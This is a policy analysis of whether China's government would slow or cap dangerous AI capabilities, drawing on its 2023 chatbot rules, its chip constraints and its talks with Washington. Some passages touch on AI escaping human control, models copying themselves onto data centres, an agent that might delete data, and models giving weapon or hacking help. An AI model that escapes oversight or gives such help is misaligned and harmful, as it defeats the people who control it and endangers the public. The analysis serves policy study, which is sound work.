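Beijing has accepted large economic losses to control its technology companies, and in 2023 it kept chatbots from the public for months while officials finished the rules. It accepted the largest losses when its leaders thought Chinese AI was strong and the economy could absorb them. When growth weakened and ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind, they softened the rules. No public record shows Beijing delaying a model because of its capabilities.

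### The crackdown of 2020–2022

In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share offering just before trading was due to begin. Over the next two years the state investigated and fined leading technology companies and sometimes took seats on their boards. It opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after Didi listed in the United States (Singer and Sheehan 2025, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*). It also wrecked a for-profit tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. In 2021 it limited children to about three hours of online games a week and stopped approving new games for about eight months.

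China fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, about 200,000 times the maximum fine for failing to explain a recommendation algorithm. The small fines in China's AI rules therefore do not show how large a penalty the state is willing to impose on a company.

The crackdown is the best precedent for the view that Beijing would sacrifice growth to reduce a risk. But the risks it wanted to reduce were inequality, monopoly and companies with too much influence. Its leaders also didn't expect the crackdown to set back China's technology. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition at the time, and many in the Party believed China had caught up with the United States in key areas of AI. The leaders accepted lower profits and share prices, which is different from knowingly letting a rival take the lead in a technology they consider vital.

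Beijing relented when the economy weakened. Economic growth fell to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and property investment dropped by 10 per cent. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, after which the government temporarily stopped publishing the figure. Protests against the Zero COVID lockdowns in late 2022 made recovery more urgent.

Abiri and Huang note that Zero COVID was itself a political principle, and that China ended the precautions quickly once the principle changed. A foreign government that relied on Chinese restraint in AI would have to worry about a similar reversal.

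### Does strictness follow confidence?

Singer and Sheehan divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras. They argue that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and uses technology to promote growth when it feels vulnerable. A healthy economy makes control easier to sustain.

| Era | Economy | Confidence in Chinese AI | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Low, since China saw itself as catching up | Heavy investment and few rules |
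| 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | High, especially in facial recognition | Crackdown, and rules on algorithms and synthetic media |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023 | Low after ChatGPT | Softer rules on generative AI |
| Since early 2025 | Weak | High after DeepSeek's R1 model | Mixed |

Economic growth alone is a poor predictor of strict regulation. Growth was healthy in the first era, when China had hardly any AI rules, and the crackdown began in 2020, the weakest year in the table. The CAC issued the Deep Synthesis Provisions in November 2022, near the end of another year of weak growth. Technological confidence fits the eras better, but the lack of rules before 2020 also has a simpler explanation. The technology was new, and few officials had thought about regulating it.

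The CAC's draft of April 2023 doesn't fit either version of the theory well. The CAC proposed extraordinarily strict rules even though the economy was weak and Chinese developers were behind. Singer and Sheehan explain that it was following its usual approach, and that others then forced it to compromise. So the theory may describe who wins arguments inside the Chinese system better than what "Beijing" wants. The CAC favours control whether the economy is strong or weak, but the economic planners have more influence when it is weak.

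With only four eras to explain and two possible causes to draw on, this kind of explanation could be made to fit almost any history. The two causes have also pointed in opposite directions since 2025, because DeepSeek restored the leadership's confidence while the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan accept that this makes Beijing's next moves harder to predict.

Beijing has since added rules on labels and AI companions and proposed export controls, but the CAC has also approved models faster. Companies completed filings for 64 generative AI services in 2023, 238 in 2024 and 446 in 2025. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials have grown more confident that they can control models' output. They also note that a chatbot's mistake about Tiananmen reaches one user, while a post on social media can reach millions. If they are right, Beijing can now keep control while slowing AI progress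 less, and faster approvals don't mean that it cares less about control.

DeepSeek has faced tighter control. Officials in Zhejiang reportedly screen investors before they can meet its managers and have told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees have reportedly handed in their passports. These measures could deprive the company of money and useful contacts abroad, which would sacrifice a little progress for control. But they seem intended to stop DeepSeek's knowledge from leaving China.

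### How the rules of 2023 became softer

The Generative AI Measures are the clearest case in which control and AI progress conflicted directly. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and the final text on 13 July. The table compares the main provisions of the two versions, with some details from *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025).

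| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Not limited to services for the public | Services for the public in mainland China, with research and internal use exempt |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective steps to improve it in these respects |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
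| Unlawful output | Providers must fine-tune the model within three months | Providers must stop it, correct the model and report it, with no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment | All providers serving the public | Services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" |
| Users' real names | Required | Not required |
| Development | Less prominent than security | Equal weight with security, and support for shared computing and public training data |

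No developer could have met the draft's standard for data and output, because language models make factual mistakes and nobody can check that every sentence in a collection of billions is true and objective. The CAC made it possible to obey the law by replacing the guarantee with a duty to improve.

The CAC gave up much less on politics. It dropped demands that would have stopped the industry but kept those that protect the Party, including the duty to uphold core socialist values and the security assessment. For anyone hoping for rules on dangerous capabilities, the worst change was the narrower scope, because it exempted research and internal use, the stage at which a developer first learns what its model can do.

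Scholars publicly pressed for these changes at roundtables and in articles. They proposed specific amendments, and the final text adopted many of them. Wang Liming, a prominent law professor, argued that the greatest danger for China was falling behind technologically. Zhang Linghan, a leading scholar of AI law, used the Party's language to make the same point in an article titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

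Companies lobbied more quietly, above all Baidu, which had released its Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft appeared. The NDRC, China's economic planning agency, signed the final text second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. The order of signatures is one measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy, so the NDRC probably had a lot of influence over it. Officials have not published their discussions, and outsiders can't tell whether the scholars, Baidu or the planners had the most influence.

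The rules still delayed product launches. According to the Singaporean broadcaster Channel NewsAsia, companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its work, and released several major products after the Measures took effect in August. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone at the end of that month, more than five months after the first invited users tried it. This is the best evidence that Beijing will hold back AI products for the sake of control. But the companies could keep training better models while they waited, so they lost more in customers and feedback than in research progress.

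### Did the rules hold Chinese models back?

In 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China was a weaker competitor in AI than many Americans feared, partly because censorship and regulation would hold its language models back. They concluded that the United States could regulate its own developers without letting China take the lead. Abiri and Huang also expected a slowdown.

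Chinese models stayed behind American ones, but by much less than the prediction suggests. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025 while the Measures were in force, came close to the most advanced American models. CAISI's April 2026 evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. A Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times reported that Chinese start-ups made significant progress in closing the gap that summer.

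Chinese state media prefer a different measure. Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. This figure and the eight-month estimate can both be right, because several months of progress may add only a few points on a test where the best models already score highly. CAISI and Global Times have opposing interests in the answer. Laboratories in both countries have also released stronger models since April.

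The lag in months is the more useful figure for deciding whether American restraint is safe, because it shows roughly how long America could pause before Chinese developers caught up at their present pace. They might slow down during a pause, since they learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from.

### Chips or rules?

The lag began before either American chip controls or the Generative AI Measures could have caused it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, only a month after Washington restricted exports of advanced chips and nine months before the Measures took effect. Singer and Sheehan write that Chinese leaders had until then thought of AI mainly in terms of particular uses, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition. Officials did not yet see how much generative models could do.

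Since then the rules have applied continuously while the gap has narrowed, so they can't have been a very heavy burden. Filing delays a public launch, whereas a shortage of chips limits how large a model a company can train and how many experiments it can run. Beijing officials say a filing in their city takes two months on average. Nobody has shown that a filing held up DeepSeek V4 Pro, but a two-month delay would explain a quarter of the eight-month gap CAISI reported.

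The chip controls had little effect at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the limits. By mid-2025, Singer and Sheehan thought the shortage might be hurting Chinese companies and might have delayed DeepSeek's R2 model. The largest known Chinese training run used about a fifth of the compute in California's threshold, which is consistent with a shortage. Chips therefore probably account for more of the present lag than the rules do, but no study has separated the two effects.

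The rules may also slow developers indirectly by deterring investors. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan attribute the fall to slow growth, geopolitical uncertainty and regulatory scrutiny.

China's low purchases of American AI chips may show that Beijing has accepted slower progress now to make Chinese AI stronger later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is the most advanced one that China can buy under licence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese customers had ordered few of them as they tried to build their own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If Beijing discouraged the purchases, it gave up faster progress to become independent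 of American suppliers.

### What Beijing wants from AI now

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes six priority areas, ranging from faster scientific research to better government, and a target of 90 per cent adoption of AI applications across large parts of the economy within five years. Local governments had already begun setting their own targets. The government of Liaoning, a north-eastern province, for instance, aims to build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

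AI Plus is mainly about using AI widely, which does not always require the most powerful model. A hospital that wants help with its records can use a cheap open model from last year. Beijing could therefore limit the most advanced models and still pursue much of the plan. But a country that runs its factories and public services on AI will find it harder to switch a model off, and its companies will want better models for scientific research and complicated tasks.

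The comprehensive AI law has moved much more slowly. The State Council put it on its legislative plan in June 2023, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, an influential state think tank, published a model text that August. The government then delayed the law as part of its turn towards growth and revised its narrower rules instead. China still has no comprehensive AI law, although an NDRC official promised in November 2026 to speed up work on it. The delay is less significant than it looks, because the 2017 national AI plan set 2030 as the date for a more complete system of AI laws.

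Alibaba plans to build models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters for longer and more complex tasks. They would be roughly two to four times the size of Qwen4-Max, its November 2026 flagship. The proposed export controls would make such models harder to send abroad, but Beijing has not publicly objected to Alibaba building them. Even TC260's latest safety framework calls innovation the first priority.

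### How China answered the calls to slow down

In June and July 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media covered the statements, but Chinese officials said little. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that America's ability to slow down would depend on its lead over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter chip controls and action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American models.

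Beijing reacted within days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. China Daily described the American executives' proposals as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and compared the proposals to club membership rules written before the guest list is announced.

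Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argue that these attacks were mostly about how Amodei described China and contained little about slowing down. They found scepticism rather than outright rejection among Chinese technologists and policy specialists, many of whom doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan unworkable. In private, some influential specialists said they were increasingly concerned about the most advanced models and interested in slowing development as one response.

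The official reaction to Amodei's essay is weak evidence about whether Beijing would slow AI development. The essay asked China to accept a permanent disadvantage in chips while others designed the rules, so even a government willing to slow down on equal terms would have rejected it. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that China was certainly not receptive to a slowdown on American companies' terms. The Greek news site Enikos, which relays the interview, also quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume.

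Still, Beijing did not respond with an offer to limit Chinese training runs if America limited its own. It called for openness and for global governance under the United Nations. Chinese commentators also doubt American promises, much as Americans doubt Chinese ones. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times that no company would actually slow down, because each wanted the others to do so while it kept going.

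### What came of the talks with Washington?

The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks stalled. Singer and Sheehan report that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss safety, while the Chinese delegation consisted more of diplomats with other priorities. A new dialogue began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it.

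Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that during Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Greek technology magazine InfoCom points out that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. It is unclear, for example, whether Beijing would have to tell Washington if a Chinese model escaped from a test environment.

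The proposed agenda is more ambitious. Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange pre-release testing methods for advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared tests could help Chinese officials recognise a dangerous model, which they do not learn to do through the filing procedure.

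Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was more general, reporting that Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither version would require a laboratory in either country to train a smaller model or delay a release.

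Officials set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. No public result of that round is known. The talks continue alongside a dispute over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, Beijing could ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety. Such a trade would show that Beijing was willing to give up some AI progress in exchange for something else, but the chips would let Chinese developers train larger models.

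### Has Beijing ever delayed a model because it was dangerous?

The known delays all have other explanations. Chinese companies held back chatbots in 2023 because the CAC had not finished its rules, which were mainly about content. DeepSeek's R2 may have been late because the company lacked chips. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at hacking, but the company appears to have made that decision itself. The weaker cyber abilities of several models released in November may be partly due to the proposed export ban, which was not yet in force.

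Beijing has had at least one good opportunity to delay a model's release for safety reasons. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 despite the hacking ability that British and American testers had found in it. Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government has said that officials asked the company to wait.

Chinese authorities could have intervened privately in other cases, and a laboratory ordered to shelve a model would have little reason to announce it. The absence of a public case is therefore weaker evidence in China than in the United States, where Anthropic published a statement within days of the order against Claude Fable 5.

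Chinese models have also usually gained dangerous abilities later than American ones. Holding back Kimi K3 would have kept a capable model off the internet, but American laboratories already had models that were better at hacking, and officials could reasonably have thought that a delay would hurt Moonshot more than it protected China. They would face a harder choice if a Chinese laboratory were the first to build a model with some dangerous ability, because a delay would then do the most good, but China would lose a lead it has wanted since 2017.

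## Would control over content carry over to control over capabilities?

Beijing could adapt much of its system for policing chatbots to control dangerous capabilities. Most importantly, though, officials would also have to learn what a model can do while the company is still training it, and be willing to stop a product that works.

### What each instrument would need

Registration would be the easiest control to adapt. Sheehan describes the algorithm registry as "regulatory scaffolding", because ministries can reuse it in each new regulation and change what companies have to disclose. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm, so officials are used to asking for technical detail. But companies register a service shortly before offering it to the public. For registration to limit capabilities, companies would have to register a large model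 before training it, and officials would need the power to refuse registration or attach conditions.

In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, James Zhang, Miles Kodama and four colleagues propose two additions to pre-release testing. A company would have to test its model for catastrophic risks as well as the 31 risks already covered, perhaps using a set of tests from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It would also have to keep a frontier safety policy listing dangerous abilities its current model lacks and the precautions it will take if a later model acquires them. They think the numerical pass marks in the 2025 filing standard show that regulators are willing to set "capability-based" standards. That seems too generous, since the pass marks are based on how many of a model's answers are acceptable, not on what it is able to do.

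A test for dangerous capabilities also has to treat rare failures differently. Suppose a model from Heron, the imaginary Beijing start-up, gives usable instructions for a biological weapon in one conversation out of 1,000. It would easily pass a test that allows 10 per cent of answers to be bad. But someone who asked 1,000 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting the instructions at least once. Testers would therefore have to switch off the model's safeguards and try many times to find the worst thing it can do.

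To restrain dangerous capabilities, regulators would need the power to withdraw a model before a company publishes its weights, and even when only the company's own staff use it. Chinese regulators have already restricted software they couldn't recall. In early 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency centre warned that it might misinterpret an instruction and delete emails or important data. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Such restrictions can protect institutions the state controls, but they would not stop a criminal from running a dangerous model at home.

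Self-driving cars are a better precedent for restricting AI on the grounds that it is physically dangerous. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reports that regulators slowed approvals after three students died in March 2025 in a Xiaomi car using its assisted-driving mode. Carmakers had expected approval that year and were preparing for mass production. So Beijing will sometimes put safety ahead of an industry it favours. However, it acted after a fatal crash, and the concern was that the technology didn't work well enough, whereas a model with dangerous capabilities may work very well.

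Chinese regulators also hold individual managers accountable. Managers had to sign self-assessments under the 2024 filing document, and the CAC has penalised individuals for missing labels. This gives managers a good reason to follow a clear rule, but they would have a reason not to test if officials punished them for whatever dangerous abilities their tests revealed. Regulators would need to make testing compulsory, define the forbidden result and treat managers who report a problem more leniently than those who hide it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Zhang and Kodama compare with the Chinese rules, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

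### What content control never required

A small model can produce text that insults the Party as easily as a large one can, so censors never needed to know how much computing power a company used. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why regulators of advanced AI usually want to know this. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which governments can track, and the size of a run roughly predicts the model's abilities. President Biden's executive order therefore covered large computing centres as well as large models. A centre at the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second could, at full speed, complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days.

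Whether a compute threshold would cover any known Chinese model depends on where it is set. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The largest known Chinese training run would exceed that threshold but not California's, which is ten times as high. Caputo also warns that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide, because developers increasingly improve models by letting them reason for longer when they answer. A Chinese regulator that began counting compute now would therefore still have to test the models.

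Content control never required those tests either, though China has some of the necessary expertise. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank supervised by the industry ministry, reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen. It rated two as high risk, partly out of concern about how often people without expertise could use the models to produce complete attack code. The evaluation measured a dangerous capability, but the companies did not need a good result to file their models. A Concordia AI survey, which Zhang and Kodama cite, also found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations.

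Censors had little reason to write rules for companies' internal use of AI, since a model that only a company's engineers use cannot sway public opinion. A regulator worried about losing control of AI would want to know which unreleased models a company's staff were using, what those models had access to and who could switch them off. It might also require data centre owners to watch for a model copying itself onto their machines, which Zhang and Kodama suggest as an emergency measure.

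China's content rules have no threshold at which a company must stop developing a model. A chatbot that fails the filing test goes back for more filtering, and the company can keep making it more capable. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed a stricter but voluntary framework, with "yellow lines" that trigger extra precautions and "red lines" that can halt further development or release.

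Voluntary promises to stop have a poor record in both countries. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI joined 17 other companies in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set in advance. According to Zhang and Kodama, the three Chinese companies and five of the others never published the safety frameworks they had promised. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

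### The argument from motive

Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, makes an argument for Chinese restraint that doesn't depend on the filing system. He thinks the Party would refuse to build AI it could not control. He was talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In a CNBC interview republished by Newsio (2024), he said that even if the United States didn't exist, the Chinese government would have an incentive not to build AGI "because they want to be in control".

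The argument is that the Party values its own control above almost everything else, and an AI that nobody could control would end that control. Leaders who understood this would forbid such a system for their own sake, even if they didn't trust Washington or care about anyone abroad. On this argument, the 2023 Measures matter only as further evidence of how much the Party values control.

Tegmark supported his view with a story he had heard from Elon Musk, who said he had warned Chinese officials that if they built a superintelligence, it would run the country instead of the Party. According to Tegmark, the officials reacted strongly, and China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later. The dates don't fit, because the South China Morning Post places Musk's visit at the end of May 2023, about seven weeks after the CAC had published its draft. The final text came out six weeks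 after the visit and was looser than the draft. The Measures are therefore not evidence that Musk's warning alarmed the officials, though it may well have done so.

Xi Jinping's statements are better evidence. In January 2026 he told officials that China must not let AI "spiral out of control", according to The Star. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that his July speech in Shanghai contained his first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI. Sheehan and Singer had already read TC260's 2025 framework as reflecting a fear that AI could escape human control, and therefore the Party's control. But Arcesati cautions that "controllability" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks it is unclear whether Chinese leaders share the international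 safety community's worries about AI whose goals differ from ours.

### Would the Party stop AI or try to control it?

The Party may believe that it can have AGI and still control it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC for the same article that she would not count on China to limit its AI capabilities out of fear for Party rule. Similar predictions about the internet, she said, had all been wrong. She expected China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what the technology could do at home.

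The internet is an imperfect comparison because the technology itself did not resist control, and censors could correct their mistakes afterwards. Tegmark thinks researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, the Party's experience with the internet would be a dangerous guide. But his prediction could still be wrong, because Beijing will act on what its leaders believe, and leaders who were too confident in their ability to control AGI would go ahead and build it.

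China's leaders may also be more afraid of falling behind. In his essay *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark calls the competition to build AGI a "suicide race", because both countries lose if either builds it. If China's leaders agreed with him but expected an American company to build AGI anyway, stopping their own developers would not save them, and they would give up economic growth and military power in the meantime. They would have a good reason to stop only if they believed America would stop too. So the argument from motive supports a deal between the two countries better than it supports the claim that China would stop alone.

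Some people in the Chinese industry think the country needs to catch up before it can judge the danger. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* quotes Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to reach the level at which they could "also feel the risks". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told The New York Times, in the article that The Star carried, that the Party does not want AI rules to stall economic growth, because growth matters so much to its legitimacy. A slowdown could therefore threaten the Party's hold on power as well.

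Beijing may also want the most powerful AI for itself. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Omdia analyst Lian Jye Su calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for China. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) describes China's hope that military AI will give its armed forces an overwhelming advantage.

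Tegmark thinks countries can get nearly all the benefits they want from "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Generals also don't want to lose control of their weapons. On his account, a government that wanted power would build tools and forbid AGI. But developers now use one general-purpose model to write software, run agents and look for security flaws. Each new version looks like a better tool, and without an agreed threshold it is hard to tell at which version Beijing should stop.

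The Party's desire for control makes it likely that China's leaders would act against an AI they could see escaping. That desire is much weaker evidence that they would give up a more capable model because experts predicted it might escape.

### How much should the 2023 Measures change anyone's mind?

An observation is strong evidence for a hypothesis only if it would be much less likely if the hypothesis were false. A government willing to restrain dangerous AI would probably have regulated chatbots in 2023, but one that cared only about content would almost certainly have done so too.

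The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose someone starts with a 30 per cent chance that Beijing would restrain capabilities at real cost to China, and a 70 per cent chance that it would control content only. They think the Measures had a 90 per cent chance of appearing in the first case and 85 per cent in the second. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.85) ≈ 0.31

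The Measures therefore raise the estimate by about one percentage point. The table shows the same calculation for a costly domestic cap on capabilities, again starting from 30 per cent.

| What Beijing does | Chance if it would restrain capabilities | Chance if it would control content only | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues the 2023 Measures | 90% | 85% | 31% |
| Imposes a costly domestic cap on capabilities | 40% | 5% | 77% |
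| Imposes no such cap | 60% | 95% | 21% |

The result for the cap depends heavily on the starting estimate. Someone who began at 10 per cent would rise only to 47 per cent, while someone who began at 60 per cent would rise to 92 per cent. The Measures would change either starting estimate by less than two percentage points.

The example assumes only two possibilities, but Beijing might restrain some capabilities and not others, or act only if America did. It also assumes that the cap would hold developers back. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on training runs, for instance, would be far above the largest known Chinese run and would restrict developers little at first. The fall to 21 per cent is justified only once Beijing has had a good reason to impose a cap. While American models remain more dangerous than Chinese ones, its failure to impose one is weaker evidence.

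Someone could reasonably assign different probabilities to the Measures. For example, they exempt research and internal use, which seems more likely if the government cared only about content. Someone who gave that exemption enough weight would count the Measures as slight evidence against restraint.

### What analysts expect, and what that means for a deal

Specialists mostly agree that the binding rules put content first. They disagree about what those rules suggest Beijing will do next.

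Zhang and Kodama are among the most optimistic about reusing the rules, though they accept that current measures mainly target content and security. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline of Chinese policy, calls the 2023 review of chatbots and their models a "de-facto licensing regime", and regulators could readily add conditions to a licence. After Xi's speech in July 2026, Schaefer predicted more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could release. This is consistent with her earlier doubts, because a government can test models carefully and still refuse to fall behind.

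If they are right, foreign governments could ask Beijing to add particular tests to a procedure that companies already follow. These governments could check some of the results themselves, since anyone can run the same tests on a Chinese model whose weights are public, as British and American evaluators did with Kimi K3. For closed or unreleased models, they would have to rely on what China told them.

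Singer told The New York Times that what OpenAI and Alibaba must legally do to test a model before release is "quite different", and that the Chinese rules focus more on information control and data protection. Qiheng Chen, writing for the Asia Society in 2024, similarly thought the government implicitly ranked control of information as its primary concern among risks. But Singer has also described Beijing's growing attention to catastrophic risks.

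Anyone who puts more weight on this view should expect a deal to require new duties and new inspectors. A list of filed chatbots would not show that China was complying with a limit on capabilities, so verification would have to start with chips, data centres and large training runs, which the filing system was not designed to track.

Writing about Xi's speech in DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low priority while those models lagged. She says they have paid more attention as the models approached the frontier, but that it remains to be seen whether words will lead to action. If she is right, the 2023 rules, written when Chinese developers were far behind, are weak evidence either way about what Beijing would do with a model that led the world.

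On that view, it makes sense to offer Beijing a conditional deal and see whether it accepts a limit that requires a sacrifice and that others can observe. The September 2026 summit did not test this. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed to slow anything down.

The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on at the summit may be least useful after a major incident, when it is most needed. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Schaefer argues that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. She thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on open weights. But she also thinks its handling of COVID-19 suggests it would close itself off rather than share what had happened. A deal that relied on each country to report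 its own accidents could therefore fail just as China became more willing to restrain its developers.
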